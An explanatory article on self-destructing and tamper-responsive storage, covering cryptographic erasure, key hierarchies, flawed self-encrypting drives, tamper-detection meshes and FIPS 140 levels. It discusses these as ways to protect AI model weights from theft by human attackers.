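# Storage that destroys or corrupts its contents when breached, and its use for AI model weights

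## Model weights, breaches and what destruction can protect

Self-destructing storage makes its contents useless when someone breaks into it. Most working designs keep the data encrypted and erase the key as soon as they detect an intrusion, which is called zeroization. Some also destroy the chip, and a few proposals aim for data that reads incorrectly on any machine except the one it belongs to. The usual commercial example is the hardware security module (HSM), a sealed device that stores cryptographic keys and encrypts and decrypts data internally, so that the keys never leave it. Some HSMs on the market already erase their keys when they detect tampering.

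People who work on AI security have taken up the idea because an advanced AI model is a very large file, and whoever copies the file can run the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American policy research organisation RAND recommended developing HSM-like devices with an interface made for machine learning.

### What the file is and where its copies lie

The file holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Producing them takes data, research and a great deal of computing. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both old models by now. Using the weights takes much less. A thief needs computers to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). The thief also needs the architecture, meaning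 the layout the numbers fit into, but may be able to work it out from the weights. Once the thief can run the model, the developer's monitoring and usage restrictions no longer apply, and the developer can't recall the file. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and points to a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

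The size is easy to work out. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up

10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes (TB).

Two terabytes of weights fit on a single solid-state drive, which a burglar could easily carry. Copying them out over a network would take about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, or about six months at one megabit per second. RAND treats the size of frontier models as an advantage for defenders because bulk copying is easier to notice and block.

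A developer never has just one copy. The weights of a model in service typically lie in several places at once:

- **Storage arrays**, the banks of drives from which servers load the model.
- **Backups**, often at another site, and often under less scrutiny than the original.
- **Drives in transit**, when staff move a model between sites on physical media.
- **Host memory**, the ordinary working memory of a server, through which weights may pass on their way to the accelerators.
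- **Accelerator memory**, attached to the GPUs or similar processors that do the model's arithmetic.

The first three can stay encrypted the whole time. Accelerator memory is harder to protect because the processor has to compute on unencrypted data. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) therefore call for tamper protection around compute cores and accelerator memory in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for AI data centres. But a large model is spread across many accelerators. If each has 192 gigabytes of memory, the 2 TB model needs eleven, and a thief who managed to freeze the contents of one would have less than a tenth of the file.

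### Tamper-resistant, tamper-evident, tamper-responsive

These three similar-sounding words describe different protections. The definitions here follow *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers.

Some relevant attackers lack the resources to break into a tamper-resistant device, such as a circuit board covered in hard resin, but others have them. A tamper-evident device, such as one with a seal that tears, lets an inspector tell quickly and cheaply that someone has been inside, but it doesn't stop anyone. A tamper-responsive device (O'Gara and colleagues write "tamper-respondent") detects the interference and acts on it, for example by deleting its keys when the case opens. They reserve "tamper-proof" for measures that no relevant attacker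 has the means to defeat, and they concede that a perfect guarantee may be hard to achieve.

For secrecy the timing matters a lot. A torn seal discovered on Tuesday is good reason to stop trusting the machine, but if the intruder read out the weights on Sunday, the discovery changes nothing about who has them. Resistance buys time. Only a response can use that time to get rid of the secret before the intruder reaches it, which gives a rough condition for the whole scheme to work:

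time to detect + time to erase < time the attacker needs to read the secret.

The secret on the right-hand side is often tiny. An attacker who already holds the encrypted 2 TB file needs only its 256-bit key, which is 32 bytes long. So the hours it takes to copy a model don't protect it if its key is exposed.

### Four breaches

**A stolen drive.** *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study on protecting research know-how, lists the removal of devices and storage among the ways attackers get at AI secrets. Whether self-destruction helps depends almost entirely on where the encryption key is. If the key stayed behind in another machine, the thief has two terabytes of unreadable data, and self-destruction would add little. The owner can also make the data permanently unreadable by destroying every remaining copy of the key (cryptographic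 erasure), even after the drive has crossed a border. If the key travelled inside the drive or in the same crate, a response built into the drive could save the secret, provided it still has power. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an electronic safeguard may lapse when the hardware is unplugged, and suggest batteries, capacitors or a continuous power supply during shipment.

Destruction has the most to offer against an intruder probing a running machine. The weights are unencrypted, the keys are in use, and the attacker needs time with the hardware. The owner may also lose little, since only the working copy is destroyed and the storage array still has the model. The attacker might be a burglar, but Nevo, the first-named author of RAND's 2024 report, points in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* to insiders with legitimate physical access. O'Gara and colleagues note that scanning electron microscopes,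 which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them, are getting cheaper. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the makers of commercial accelerators leave physical attack out of the threats they design against, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips are an example.

RAND also lists side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from a machine's electromagnetic emissions, power draw or timing. If the attacker does this from outside the case, a sensor that detects opening won't trigger a response.

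**Armed or legal seizure of a site.** The attackers act openly and take everything in the building, including servers, spare drives, on-site backups and possibly the staff. RAND includes armed break-in and military takeover among its 38 attack vectors. It says that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working by stealth, and that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil.

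Police routinely seize servers, and two seizures made the news in the Netherlands in October 2026. *Police quietly seize left-wing activist server for US government* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that Amsterdam police took a server belonging to Autistici/Inventati, a dissolved network that had provided online services to left-wing groups. A spokesperson said that an image of the server, a complete copy of its contents, would go "straight to America". Later that month, police removed dozens of servers from a data centre in the province of Limburg that had allegedly hosted cyberattacks, phishing and child abuse material. They obtained information on more than 3,000 customers, according to *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Neither report concerns AI weights, but they show how data gets copied after machines are seized. A disk image is worth very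 little to its recipient if the disk was encrypted and the key no longer exists.

Destruction can protect weights against seizure if it finishes before the intruders control the machines and nobody within their reach can undo it. A manager who can restore the key from a safe can be forced to do so at gunpoint or by a court order. RAND's benchmark for its highest security level includes an "irrecoverable key policy", which rules out alternative access and key retrieval. This removes the reason to coerce anyone, but it also means the owner can't regain access.

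**Remote copying over the network.** Once an attacker has copied the weights, erasing the original hurts only the owner, because the copy is identical. A defender who notices the transfer halfway could in principle erase what remains, and half a model won't run as it stands. But cutting the connection also stops the transfer, and the owner keeps the weights. The better defence is to make the transfer slow enough to catch, which is why Thiergart and colleagues want a physical cap on the bandwidth leaving the systems that hold weights. The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about output limits in general. Some called them an incredibly useful tool with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to it.

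An attacker can steal a model without accessing the weights file. RAND lists model extraction and model distillation, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct it or to train an imitation. Sensors and erasable keys around the stored weights don't protect against these attacks.

The same limit applies to copies held elsewhere. If a company puts nine copies of a model in sealed, self-erasing enclosures and leaves a tenth on a research server, an attacker will go for the tenth. RAND lists additional, less secure copies as a separate attack vector and notes that they can undo otherwise comprehensive security. Self-erasing hardware is therefore useful only if the company also reduces the number of copies and keeps track of the rest.

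### Secrecy, availability and the hardware itself

"Protecting the weights" can mean keeping them secret or keeping them available to their owner, and destroying them serves secrecy at the expense of availability. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) lost availability in 2026. In early March, Iranian drones directly struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third facility in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). AWS described structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from putting out fires. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain, UAE* (Markovic, 2026) reports that six months later AWS gave up on data it could not restore, which was everything hosted only in its Bahrain region or only in one of the three zones of its UAE region. In Bahrain the damage reached several zones and exceeded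 what the company's redundancy was designed to survive. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

That loss did not require a theft. If the owner has only one copy, a successful zeroization destroys the data just as a drone strike would. A second copy elsewhere would guard against either loss, but it could also be stolen. Designers of self-destructing storage therefore have to balance the risk of loss against the risk of theft. RAND's highest level puts security well ahead of availability. Thiergart and colleagues list confidentiality, integrity (nobody has altered the data) and availability together as their objectives.

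Preventing later use of the hardware is a separate goal. A thief who finds the weights erased still has valuable, working accelerators that can run another model. O'Gara and colleagues describe ways to disable the chip itself, by deleting the key it needs to start up, blowing internal fuses, or physically breaking the silicon. Their main concern is enforcing rules on AI development, so the person tampering may well be the chip's owner, who has every right to the weights but wants to get around a restriction. Disabling the chip suits that case, but it doesn't keep weights on a separate storage array secret.

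### How strong an attacker

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues restate these attackers in full. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop an amateur working alone for a few days with up to $1,000. SL2 should stop a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. SL3 should stop ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, as well as insiders, who have less money but better access. SL4 should stop the standard operations of leading state agencies, with about 100 people, a year and $10 million. SL5 should stop the few highest-priority operations of the most capable states, in which about 1,000 experts whose knowledge is years ahead of public research work for years with up to $1 billion, state infrastructure and legal cover.

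An SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attacker, but RAND defines an SL5 system more tentatively, as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and some of its experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder an attacker of that class. Nevo likewise wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against such operations. The group behind the draft SL5 standard wants to make that level of protection possible by 2028 or 2029. For self-destructing hardware, the years the definition gives the attacker may matter more than the money. An attacker with that much time could buy several enclosures of the same model and practice on them in a laboratory until they could open one without triggering its sensors, before trying the one that holds the weights.

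## Destroying a key instead of the data

Two terabytes is a lot to erase while someone is breaking in, so most designs erase the encryption key instead. Erasing the key is easy, but it's much harder to be sure that no other copy exists and that the data can't be read without it.

### How the keys fit together

Most systems use at least two layers of keys:

1. A random 256-bit data key encrypts the weights. The drives hold only the encrypted file, called the ciphertext.
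2. A wrapping key encrypts the data key. The wrapped data key is useless on its own, so it can sit on the same drive as the ciphertext and in every backup.
3. The wrapping key stays in a small memory that the device can erase on command, and the device never writes it anywhere else.

If E(k, x) means "x encrypted under key k", the drive holds two things:

ciphertext = E(data key, weights)

wrapped key = E(wrapping key, data key)

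To load the model, the device uses the wrapping key to recover the data key, then uses the data key to decrypt the weights. Once the device erases the wrapping key, nobody can recover the data key from its wrapped form. Without the data key, every copy of the encrypted weights is unreadable, including backups stored elsewhere.

The second layer lets one wrapping key protect every data key, so the device doesn't have to keep the data keys themselves in the erasable memory. There is usually more than one. According to *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard, 2026), a 2025 revision of the standard for the encryption method in most self-encrypting drives recommends putting at most 1 tebibyte (about 1.1 TB) under one key and sets a hard limit of 256 tebibytes. By that recommendation, a 2 TB model needs two data keys, and a company with many models and training checkpoints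 needs far more. The owner can also replace the wrapping key by re-encrypting a few short data keys, without rewriting terabytes of weights.

The drawback is that a mistaken erasure makes just as much data unreadable as a justified one. An owner can limit the loss by wrapping the same data key under two wrapping keys held at different sites. If the first site's wrapping key is erased, the second site can still read the data. However, an attacker who has the ciphertext from the first site can also read all of it after obtaining the second site's wrapping key.

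A running machine has already unwrapped the data key, so it also has to erase its working copy of that key and any decrypted weights in memory.

### Four hundred seconds

Suppose a device tries to overwrite the weights themselves, at 5 gigabytes per second. One pass takes

2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ (5 × 10⁹ bytes per second) = 400 seconds,

or nearly seven minutes. An intruder who cuts the power after one minute still gets 1.7 TB. Dividing the file among ten drives that overwrite in parallel would bring the time down to 40 seconds, as long as all ten keep their power.

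Overwriting can also miss data. Solid-state drives contain more flash memory than the user can access, and they move data around so that no part wears out early (wear levelling). In the July 2025 draft of its erasure guidelines, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical capacity and 900 GB available to the user. Old data can remain in the other 124 GB, which ordinary write commands don't reach.

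Overwriting a 32-byte key at the same 5 GB/s would take 6.4 billionths of a second, although in practice handling the command takes much longer than the write. According to the NIST draft, cryptographic erasure typically takes a fraction of a second. That time hardly depends on how much data the key protects. Erasure therefore adds little to the defender's response time, most of which is spent detecting the intrusion.

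The ciphertext remains in place, and a thief can keep it for decades in the hope of breaking it. The NIST draft rates the remaining protection by the weaker of the key and the encryption method. A trillion computers, each trying a trillion keys a second, would need about 10⁴⁵ years to guess a truly random 256-bit key. A flaw in the encryption method, or in how the device chose the key, would be a more realistic worry.

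### Forgetting a backup tape

The idea of erasing data by destroying its key goes back at least to *A Revocable Backup System* (Boneh and Lipton, 1996), which addressed the problem of removing deleted files from backup tapes. Many institutions copied their whole file system to tape every month and kept the tapes indefinitely, so a file remained on the tapes after a user deleted it. Finding and wiping it on every tape was slow, and an operator could easily miss a tape.

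Their system encrypts each chosen file under its own random key before writing it to tape. To delete the file from all the tapes, the system erases the key, so nobody has to mount them. Users can also schedule key changes. If the system makes a new key for a document every month and keeps only the last twelve old ones, backups more than a year old become unreadable.

The keys are stored together in a file, which also needs a backup because losing it in a disk crash would make every tape useless. But writing the file to tape unencrypted would preserve the keys that users wanted to delete. Boneh and Lipton's solution is an early key hierarchy. At each backup, the system generates a new master key, encrypts the key file under it, and discards the old master key. A deleted key can therefore be recovered from the latest tape until the next backup. With daily backups, the deletion becomes final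 within 24 hours, which is acceptable for old email but much too slow to protect data during a burglary.

Somebody still has to look after the current master key. Boneh and Lipton suggest that the operator write it on paper or a floppy disk and destroy the previous copy, or that an outside server hold the means of recovering it and erase its own old keys every day. They also note that a court can order the owner of an ordinary encrypted file to hand over the key, but that in their system the owner of a deleted file no longer has a key to give.

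Tim May, in *"Forward Privacy" for ISPs and Customers* (1996), a thread on the cypherpunks mailing list, objected that keys are data too, so the scheme just moves the problem from one set of data to another. May expected that many internet providers would back up the disk that held the keys. The objection is fair, but moving the problem helps if it also makes the problem smaller. A company can guard a 32-byte key in one place, which it can't do with every tape it ever made. That advantage is lost if routine backups copy the key too. Perlman, in *File System Design with Assured Delete*, describes the same conflict. Keeping data safe from disasters takes many copies in different places, which makes the data hard to delete reliably. Perlman's design gives the short-lived keys to an outside service that keeps them for a set time and then destroys them.

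### Self-encrypting drives and the erase command

A self-encrypting drive puts the key hierarchy inside the drive. A dedicated circuit encrypts everything on its way to the flash memory and decrypts it on the way back. The user can't switch this off, and it happens even before they set a password. The password is supposed to protect the data key, so changing it later doesn't require re-encrypting the whole drive.

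To perform a cryptographic erase, the host computer sends a standard command and the drive replaces its data key with a new random one. Everything written under the old key then decrypts to nonsense. Opal, a widely used specification from an industry body, the Trusted Computing Group, also lets the owner divide a drive into ranges with separate keys and erase one range without the others. The drive has an advantage over encryption software on the host because its controller can directly access the key's physical location, which the software may not be able to do.

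NIST's guidelines on erasing storage set out when an organisation may rely on the command. The current version is the second revision of Special Publication 800-88, Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), which replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. BitRaser, a maker of erasure software, summarises its main conditions for cryptographic erasure:

- All the sensitive data on the device was encrypted. Anything stored unencrypted needs another method.
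- The cryptography offers at least 128 bits of security strength.
- The erasure covers every related key, including wrapping keys and any keys from which the device derives others.
- Backed-up, escrowed or externally stored keys may rule the method out, because someone could use them to recover the data. (An escrowed key is one left with somebody else for safekeeping.)
- The organisation records the device, the encryption settings, how it handled the keys, and any errors.

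According to NIST's announcement (2025), the revision expands the types of key an organisation may erase for this purpose, refers to an international standard for zeroizing keys, and clarifies when externally managed keys may be acceptable. The last point matters to AI companies that keep their keys in a separate HSM.

The records are important because the ciphertext looks the same before and after a successful erasure. Blancco, another erasure company, notes that the revision separates verification, which confirms that the operation finished, from validation, which confirms that it got rid of the data. Reading the drive afterwards can't rule out a copy of the old key somewhere else.

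NIST wrote these guidelines mainly for organisations that are retiring or reusing equipment and have time to check that the conditions are met. There is no time to check during a break-in, so the owner has to meet the conditions beforehand.

Another approach is to avoid storing the data keys on the drive. Under a specification called Key Per I/O, the host supplies the keys, and the drive loses them as soon as it loses power. The Trusted Computing Group's *Key Per IO Security Subsystem Class SSC Specification FAQ* points out that this makes a stolen drive useless to the thief. Whatever machine holds the keys must then be protected.

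### Making every piece necessary

Ordinary disk encryption works in small blocks, typically 16 bytes each, and anyone with the key can decrypt one block without the others. If a drive loses one block of a trillion-weight model stored at two bytes per weight, the owner loses only eight weights. This makes storage more reliable, but it also lets an intruder who has the key and three quarters of the file read three quarters of the weights.

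Rivest (1997), in *All-or-Nothing Encryption and the Package Transform*, described a way to scramble a file so that all of it is needed to recover any of it. The file goes through the scrambling step first and ordinary encryption second. Call the blocks of the original file m₁ to mₛ. The scrambling starts with a fresh random key K′ and hides each block with it:

m′ᵢ = mᵢ ⊕ E(K′, i), for i = 1, …, s.

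The symbol ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and applying the same string twice undoes it. Next, the method computes a kind of fingerprint of each scrambled block, using a fixed key K₀ that everyone knows:

hᵢ = E(K₀, m′ᵢ ⊕ i).

Finally it adds one extra block, which hides K′ behind all the fingerprints together:

m′ₛ₊₁ = K′ ⊕ h₁ ⊕ h₂ ⊕ … ⊕ hₛ.

Someone with every block can recompute the fingerprints, remove them from the last block to get K′, and unscramble the file. If even one block is missing, they lack either a fingerprint or the last block itself, so they can't recover K′ or any of the file. A 2 TB model split into 16-byte blocks has about 125 billion blocks, and losing any one of them makes the whole model unrecoverable.

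This step uses no secret, so anyone with the whole scrambled file can reverse it. Rivest stresses that it is therefore not encryption. He wanted to strengthen short keys, at a time when US export rules could limit them to 40 bits. An attacker guessing the key to an 8-megabyte message would have to decrypt the whole message for every guess. That is about a million times as much work, so a 40-bit key would be as hard to guess as a 60-bit one. Rivest left out the formal proof, and Desai later precisely defined this resistance to key guessing in *The Security of All-or-Nothing Encryption*. The extra resistance is unnecessary with 256-bit keys.

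For self-destructing storage, the transform is useful in a different case, when the key leaks but part of the ciphertext doesn't. Suppose an intruder finds the data key in a server's memory, but the system destroys one of the four drives that hold the model. With the transform, the other three are useless. A thief who has the key also gets nothing usable if the defender cuts the connection when 99% of the scrambled file has been copied. The transform doesn't help if the thief is copying weights that a running server has already unscrambled.

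The transform does little against an insider who once had full access. Anyone who has had the whole scrambled file can work out K′, which is only 16 bytes long in this example, and write it down. If they later take the drives, they can use K′ to unscramble whichever blocks survive.

Scrambling is also slow. Rivest estimates that it makes encryption and decryption take about three times as long as usual. Unscrambling needs two passes, so a server has to go through all 2 TB before it recovers the first weight. A single damaged block probably ruins the entire file, although Rivest suggests adding error correction. A designer could also keep one scrambled block in erasable memory and wipe it in an emergency, but that block would then serve as a key, and a wrapping key does the same job with less overhead.

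### Keys that survive, and keys that were never secret

If the owner erases a wrapping key but keeps a copy in a safe, the data can still be decrypted. Under the NIST draft, an organisation can rely on key erasure when the key has been backed up or escrowed only if it is highly confident about how and where it kept that key. RAND's irrecoverable key policy allows no such copy.

Working copies of the key are easier to overlook. Encryption software usually holds its key in the computer's main memory while it runs. A self-encrypting drive is supposed to avoid this, but *Self-encrypting deception* (Meijer and van Gastel, 2019) points out that it mostly moves the key into the memory of the drive's controller, which isn't built to resist attack. The computer often also keeps a secret for unlocking the drive, so that it can wake from sleep without asking for the password again.

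Guo and Tomlinson (2026) point out in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft for NIST, that the weights themselves also get cached, for instance in accelerator memory. Erasing the key does not affect a cache that holds the weights decrypted or encrypted under a different key.

The NIST draft rules out cryptographic erasure if someone stored sensitive data on the device before switching encryption on, or if nobody knows whether that happened, because the old unencrypted data may still be there. Always-on encryption removes that problem, but a self-encrypting drive can still hold an old, unprotected copy of its key. The drive stores its data key unprotected until the owner sets a password. Setting a password writes a protected version, and wear levelling may put it in a new place and leave the old one behind. Meijer and van Gastel found that this happened about one time in twenty on Samsung's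 840 EVO, and that roughly a week of ordinary office use overwrote the old copy. They recovered a key this way but considered the attack mostly theoretical. Samsung told them that, starting with the next model in the series, it had stopped moving this data.

Erasing a key does not protect the data if the key was generated so weakly that an attacker can guess it. A 256-bit key that a device produces from only 40 bits of real randomness has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tests a billion a second can try them all in about 18 minutes and recover the key even after the device has erased it. Meijer and van Gastel found hardware random number generators in the drives whose key generation they describe, and no sign of this problem. However, they cite earlier research on a family of Western Digital portable drives that had weak keys and keys built into the product.

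### Drives that didn't need the password

Meijer and van Gastel examined nine solid-state drives from three manufacturers that together had about 60% of the market. They studied the drives' internal software to work out how each one handled its encryption keys. They assumed that the attacker had a switched-off drive and that the owner wouldn't reveal the password, which is the situation where encryption should protect data best.

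Several drives used the password only as an access check. The drive compared what the user typed with a stored value and then fetched a data key that didn't depend on the password, so someone who could alter the drive's internal software could skip the check. Other drives used the password to protect the key, but also had a second way to get the same key without a password.

| Drive | What the researchers found | Their verdict |
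|---|---|---|
| Crucial MX100 | Key not tied to the password | Compromised |
| Crucial MX200 | Same as the MX100 | Compromised |
| Crucial MX300 | Key tied to the password, but also recoverable without it | Compromised |
| SanDisk X600 | Similar second route in most configurations | Probably compromised |
| Samsung 840 EVO | Safe or unsafe depending on the locking mode | Depends |
| Samsung 850 EVO | Same dependence on the locking mode | Depends |
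| Samsung 950 PRO | Same weak mode, which they thought few owners used | Probably safe |
| Samsung T3 (portable) | Key not tied to the password | Compromised |
| Samsung T5 (portable) | Key not tied to the password | Compromised |

The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. On the T5, for example, the researchers confirmed that the key didn't depend on the password, but they didn't build a complete attack because they had already carried one out on the T3.

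A proper erase command replaces the data key, so it should work whether or not the password does anything. The flaw matters if the owner plans to destroy the password instead, perhaps by wiping it from a server during a break-in. On the worst of these drives, this would not have protected the data, because the password wasn't used to encrypt the data key, although the drive behaved as if it were. The official compliance tests missed this because they only checked that a drive responded correctly to commands.

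Many Windows users had the problem without knowing it, because BitLocker, the encryption tool built into Windows, relied by default on a drive's own encryption when the drive reported having it.

### What has changed since

Meijer and van Gastel notified Crucial and Samsung in early 2018, through the Dutch national cyber security centre, and published their first findings that November. By then Crucial had released corrected software for all its affected drives, according to TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs*. Samsung updated the T3 and T5 but told owners of its EVO drives to use software encryption. Western Digital, which owned SanDisk, learned of the problems in December 2018 and confirmed them. Seagate, whose drives weren't in the study, told CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, that its own self-encrypting drives had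 certified protections against these attacks. In a preview version of Windows 10, Microsoft changed BitLocker to use software encryption by default instead of relying on the drive's.

Patches fix particular drive models, but the deeper problem was that the Opal specification required complicated features without explaining how to build them securely, and outsiders couldn't easily inspect the results. Six years after the first disclosure, Huffman and Prewitt (2024) still made much the same complaint in a conference talk. They said that drive makers' key management varied in quality, was tedious to audit, and was extremely hard to repair after deployment.

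They were arguing for a shared open design called L.O.C.K., which Microsoft developed with Google and the drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm. It moves key handling into a separate security block on the drive's chip. According to the specification published by the CHIPS Alliance, the drive's main software never has access to the data key, and no decrypted data key remains in the device once the power is off. This is meant to fix the weakness found in the 2019 study, where control of the drive's software was often enough to get at the data. L.O.C.K. also supports attested erasure, in which the device produces evidence that it completed the erasure. One stated goal is to give cloud companies enough confidence in key deletion that they no longer have to destroy old drives.

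None of the nine drives in the study was a data-centre model, so the results are little direct evidence about the drives on which an AI company would keep its weights. They do show why the company shouldn't assume that a drive is as secure as its label claims. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists hardware-based encryption among its controls for model weights, while Meijer and van Gastel advise against relying on a drive's encryption alone. A company can follow both recommendations by encrypting the weights in software before they reach a self-encrypting drive and keeping the software's wrapping key in a separate HSM. A thief who defeats the drive's encryption must then still break the software encryption, and the company can destroy the key to that second layer without relying on the drive.

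## Detecting that an enclosure has been opened

A device can erase its key in time only if it detects the intruder. A sensor, such as a switch or a web of fine wires, changes electrically when someone disturbs it. A monitor, usually a small circuit that runs continuously, compares the sensor's reading with the expected value. If the difference is too large, the monitor activates the circuit that overwrites the key memory. All of these parts must be inside the enclosure, because an intruder who could reach the monitor from outside could disable it before opening the enclosure.

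### Switches and meshes

The simplest sensor is a switch under the lid. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the hardware security module behind Amazon's key management service. The module has a hard metal case with a removable cover, keeps its keys only in memory that loses its contents without power, and erases them when an internal switch detects tampering. A lid switch doesn't detect someone who drills through the side of the case or slides a thin probe through a gap.

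A fragile foil called a mesh covers the rest of the surface. Thin conductive tracks wind back and forth across it. The manufacturer wraps the foil around the circuit board and embeds it in epoxy resin, which makes it very hard to peel off intact. A drill bit that goes through the foil breaks a track or pushes two tracks into contact, and the monitor detects either fault. In *Can't Touch This*, Götte and Scheuermann (2022) describe the IBM 4758, a coprocessor from around 2000, as a typical example and say that commercial construction has changed little since.

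A careful intruder doesn't cut the tracks straight away. They scrape off the resin, solder a wire across a section of the mesh so that current can bypass it, and only then cut the section out. The circuit stays closed, but its resistance falls slightly because the current takes a shorter path. Götte and Scheuermann work this out for a mesh 100 mm square, in which the intruder bypasses a patch 5 mm square:

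(5 × 5) ÷ (100 × 100) = 0.0025, or 0.25% of the resistance.

To notice the change, the monitor has to measure resistance to at least 9 bits, or one part in 512, and the resistance mustn't drift for other reasons. Drift is hard to prevent in a copper mesh because copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, so a one-degree temperature change affects resistance more than the intruder does. The monitor can correct for some of this by comparing tracks that warm up together.

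Other designs measure capacitance, the ability of neighbouring tracks to store charge between them, which changes when someone cuts or moves a track. Immler and colleagues designed such a mesh with more than 30 separate tracks. Götte and Scheuermann expect it to protect very well, but note that its precise electronics are expensive and that the design limits the size of the board and the height of its components. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) explains that random manufacturing differences also make every such mesh unique, so a device can derive a key from it.

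Some attacks leave the mesh intact. Deep cold and strong radiation can make a memory chip keep data that it should have lost, so the 4758 also has temperature and radiation sensors. An abnormal supply voltage can make the monitor malfunction. A light sensor reacts when someone opens the case in a lit room. According to Götte and Scheuermann, an alarm circuit also has to withstand or detect lasers, ultrasound, vibration, gases and liquids. Each extra sensor can also trigger the erasure by mistake.

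### Why the monitor needs a battery

The easiest way to stop a monitor is to unplug the machine, so the monitor has its own battery, which also keeps it running while the device is shipped or stored. If the battery fails too, nobody can tell whether someone opened the case, rewired the sensor and closed the case again while the monitor was off. Staat and colleagues conclude that the device has to treat even a temporary loss of power as a breach.

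A designer can get much of this behaviour simply by keeping the key in memory that runs on the same battery. The key then disappears when the battery runs out, though not always immediately, so the owner loses it too. A power cut in the building does not affect the key.

Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, list other problems with batteries: extra weight, reduced robustness, a limit on how long the owner can store the device, and complications in shipping it. They also argue that a monitor that has to save power can't make very sensitive measurements. Götte and Scheuermann allow 0.1 milliamps for a monitoring circuit, which uses about 0.9 ampere-hours a year, or roughly half the capacity of a small lithium camera battery. Obermaier and Immler would rather put the research effort into battery-free enclosures whose own structure supplies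 the key.

### Inside an IBM coprocessor

IBM's current model, the 4770, is a card that plugs into a server and carries out cryptographic operations for it. It consists of two circuit boards, one of which holds the battery. According to its security policy (IBM, 2023), the card has a small battery-backed memory that it can erase quickly. A wrapping key in this memory encrypts other long-term secrets, which are stored in ordinary flash memory on the card. The card also stores its users' keys on the server, but only in encrypted form.

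In a "soft tamper", the card keeps its keys but holds itself in reset until conditions return to normal. In a "hard tamper", it erases the keys.

| What the card measures | Soft tamper (reset) | Hard tamper (keys erased) |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh | – | Any penetration |
| Low temperature | Below 0 °C | Below −38 °C |
| High temperature | Above 83 °C | Above 90 °C |
| 5-volt supply too low | Below 4.76 V | – |
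| 5-volt supply too high | Above 5.89 V | Above 6.28 V |
| Battery too low | – | Below 2.4 V |
| Battery or 3.3-volt supply too high | – | Above 4.2 V |

An unusually fast change in temperature also counts as a hard tamper. Because of the gap between the two columns, a failed fan or a poor power supply is much more likely to cause a reset than to destroy the keys. The table shows no such margin for the battery, and IBM tells owners to check for the low-battery warning as often as possible and replace the battery as soon as it appears. The lower temperature limit has a tolerance of 3 °C, so a card in transit might erase itself at −35 °C, a normal winter temperature in parts of Canada and Russia.

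In a hard tamper, a dedicated controller overwrites the key memory with zeros or random values in less than a millisecond. The card's application firmware isn't involved, so a crash or compromise there shouldn't prevent the erasure. The card is then permanently unusable because its start-up code can't finish without the erased secrets. The owner has to buy a new card even if the alarm was false.

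The owner can still recover the data without the card if they have planned for it. IBM lets administrators export the wrapping key in encrypted form, and the card can split a key into shares that reveal nothing about it until enough of them are combined. A thief or a court would then try to obtain those shares.

### What levels 3 and 4 require

Buyers usually judge these devices by FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. The current version, FIPS 140-3, has four security levels.

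At level 3, a device needs a strong case or a hard coating. If the case has a door or a removable cover, opening it must trigger zeroization. The maker must also build in circuits that react to abnormal temperatures and voltages, or show by testing that such conditions don't expose the keys. A lid switch can satisfy the rule about covers, so a device may have only its hard material to stop someone who drills through the side.

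Level 4 closes that gap by requiring a device made of several chips to have an envelope around them that detects cutting, drilling, grinding or dissolving from any direction and responds by erasing the keys. The device must also have the temperature and voltage circuits, since testing is no longer accepted in their place, and protection against faults that an attacker induces. Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*, a page from an HSM maker, describes level 4 as the only level designed for places where nobody can guarantee physical security. IBM sold its old 4758 in versions for levels 3 and 4 of an earlier version of the standard. The level 4 models had a mesh, while a level 3 model relied mainly on a contact under the cover to trigger its response.

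Very few products reach level 4. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on building controls into AI accelerators, counted four, all from IBM and Private Machines. It found little public information about how they detect tampering.

The certificates behind that count have since run out. IBM's 4769 and 4770 and Private Machines' ENFORCER R1 were all certified under the previous version, FIPS 140-2. The ENFORCER's certificate expired in May 2026, according to sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1*. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) gives the 4770's end date as 21 September 2026, when every remaining FIPS 140-2 certificate was due to become "historical". Allison explains in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that historical modules keep running, but federal agencies shouldn't include them in new purchases.

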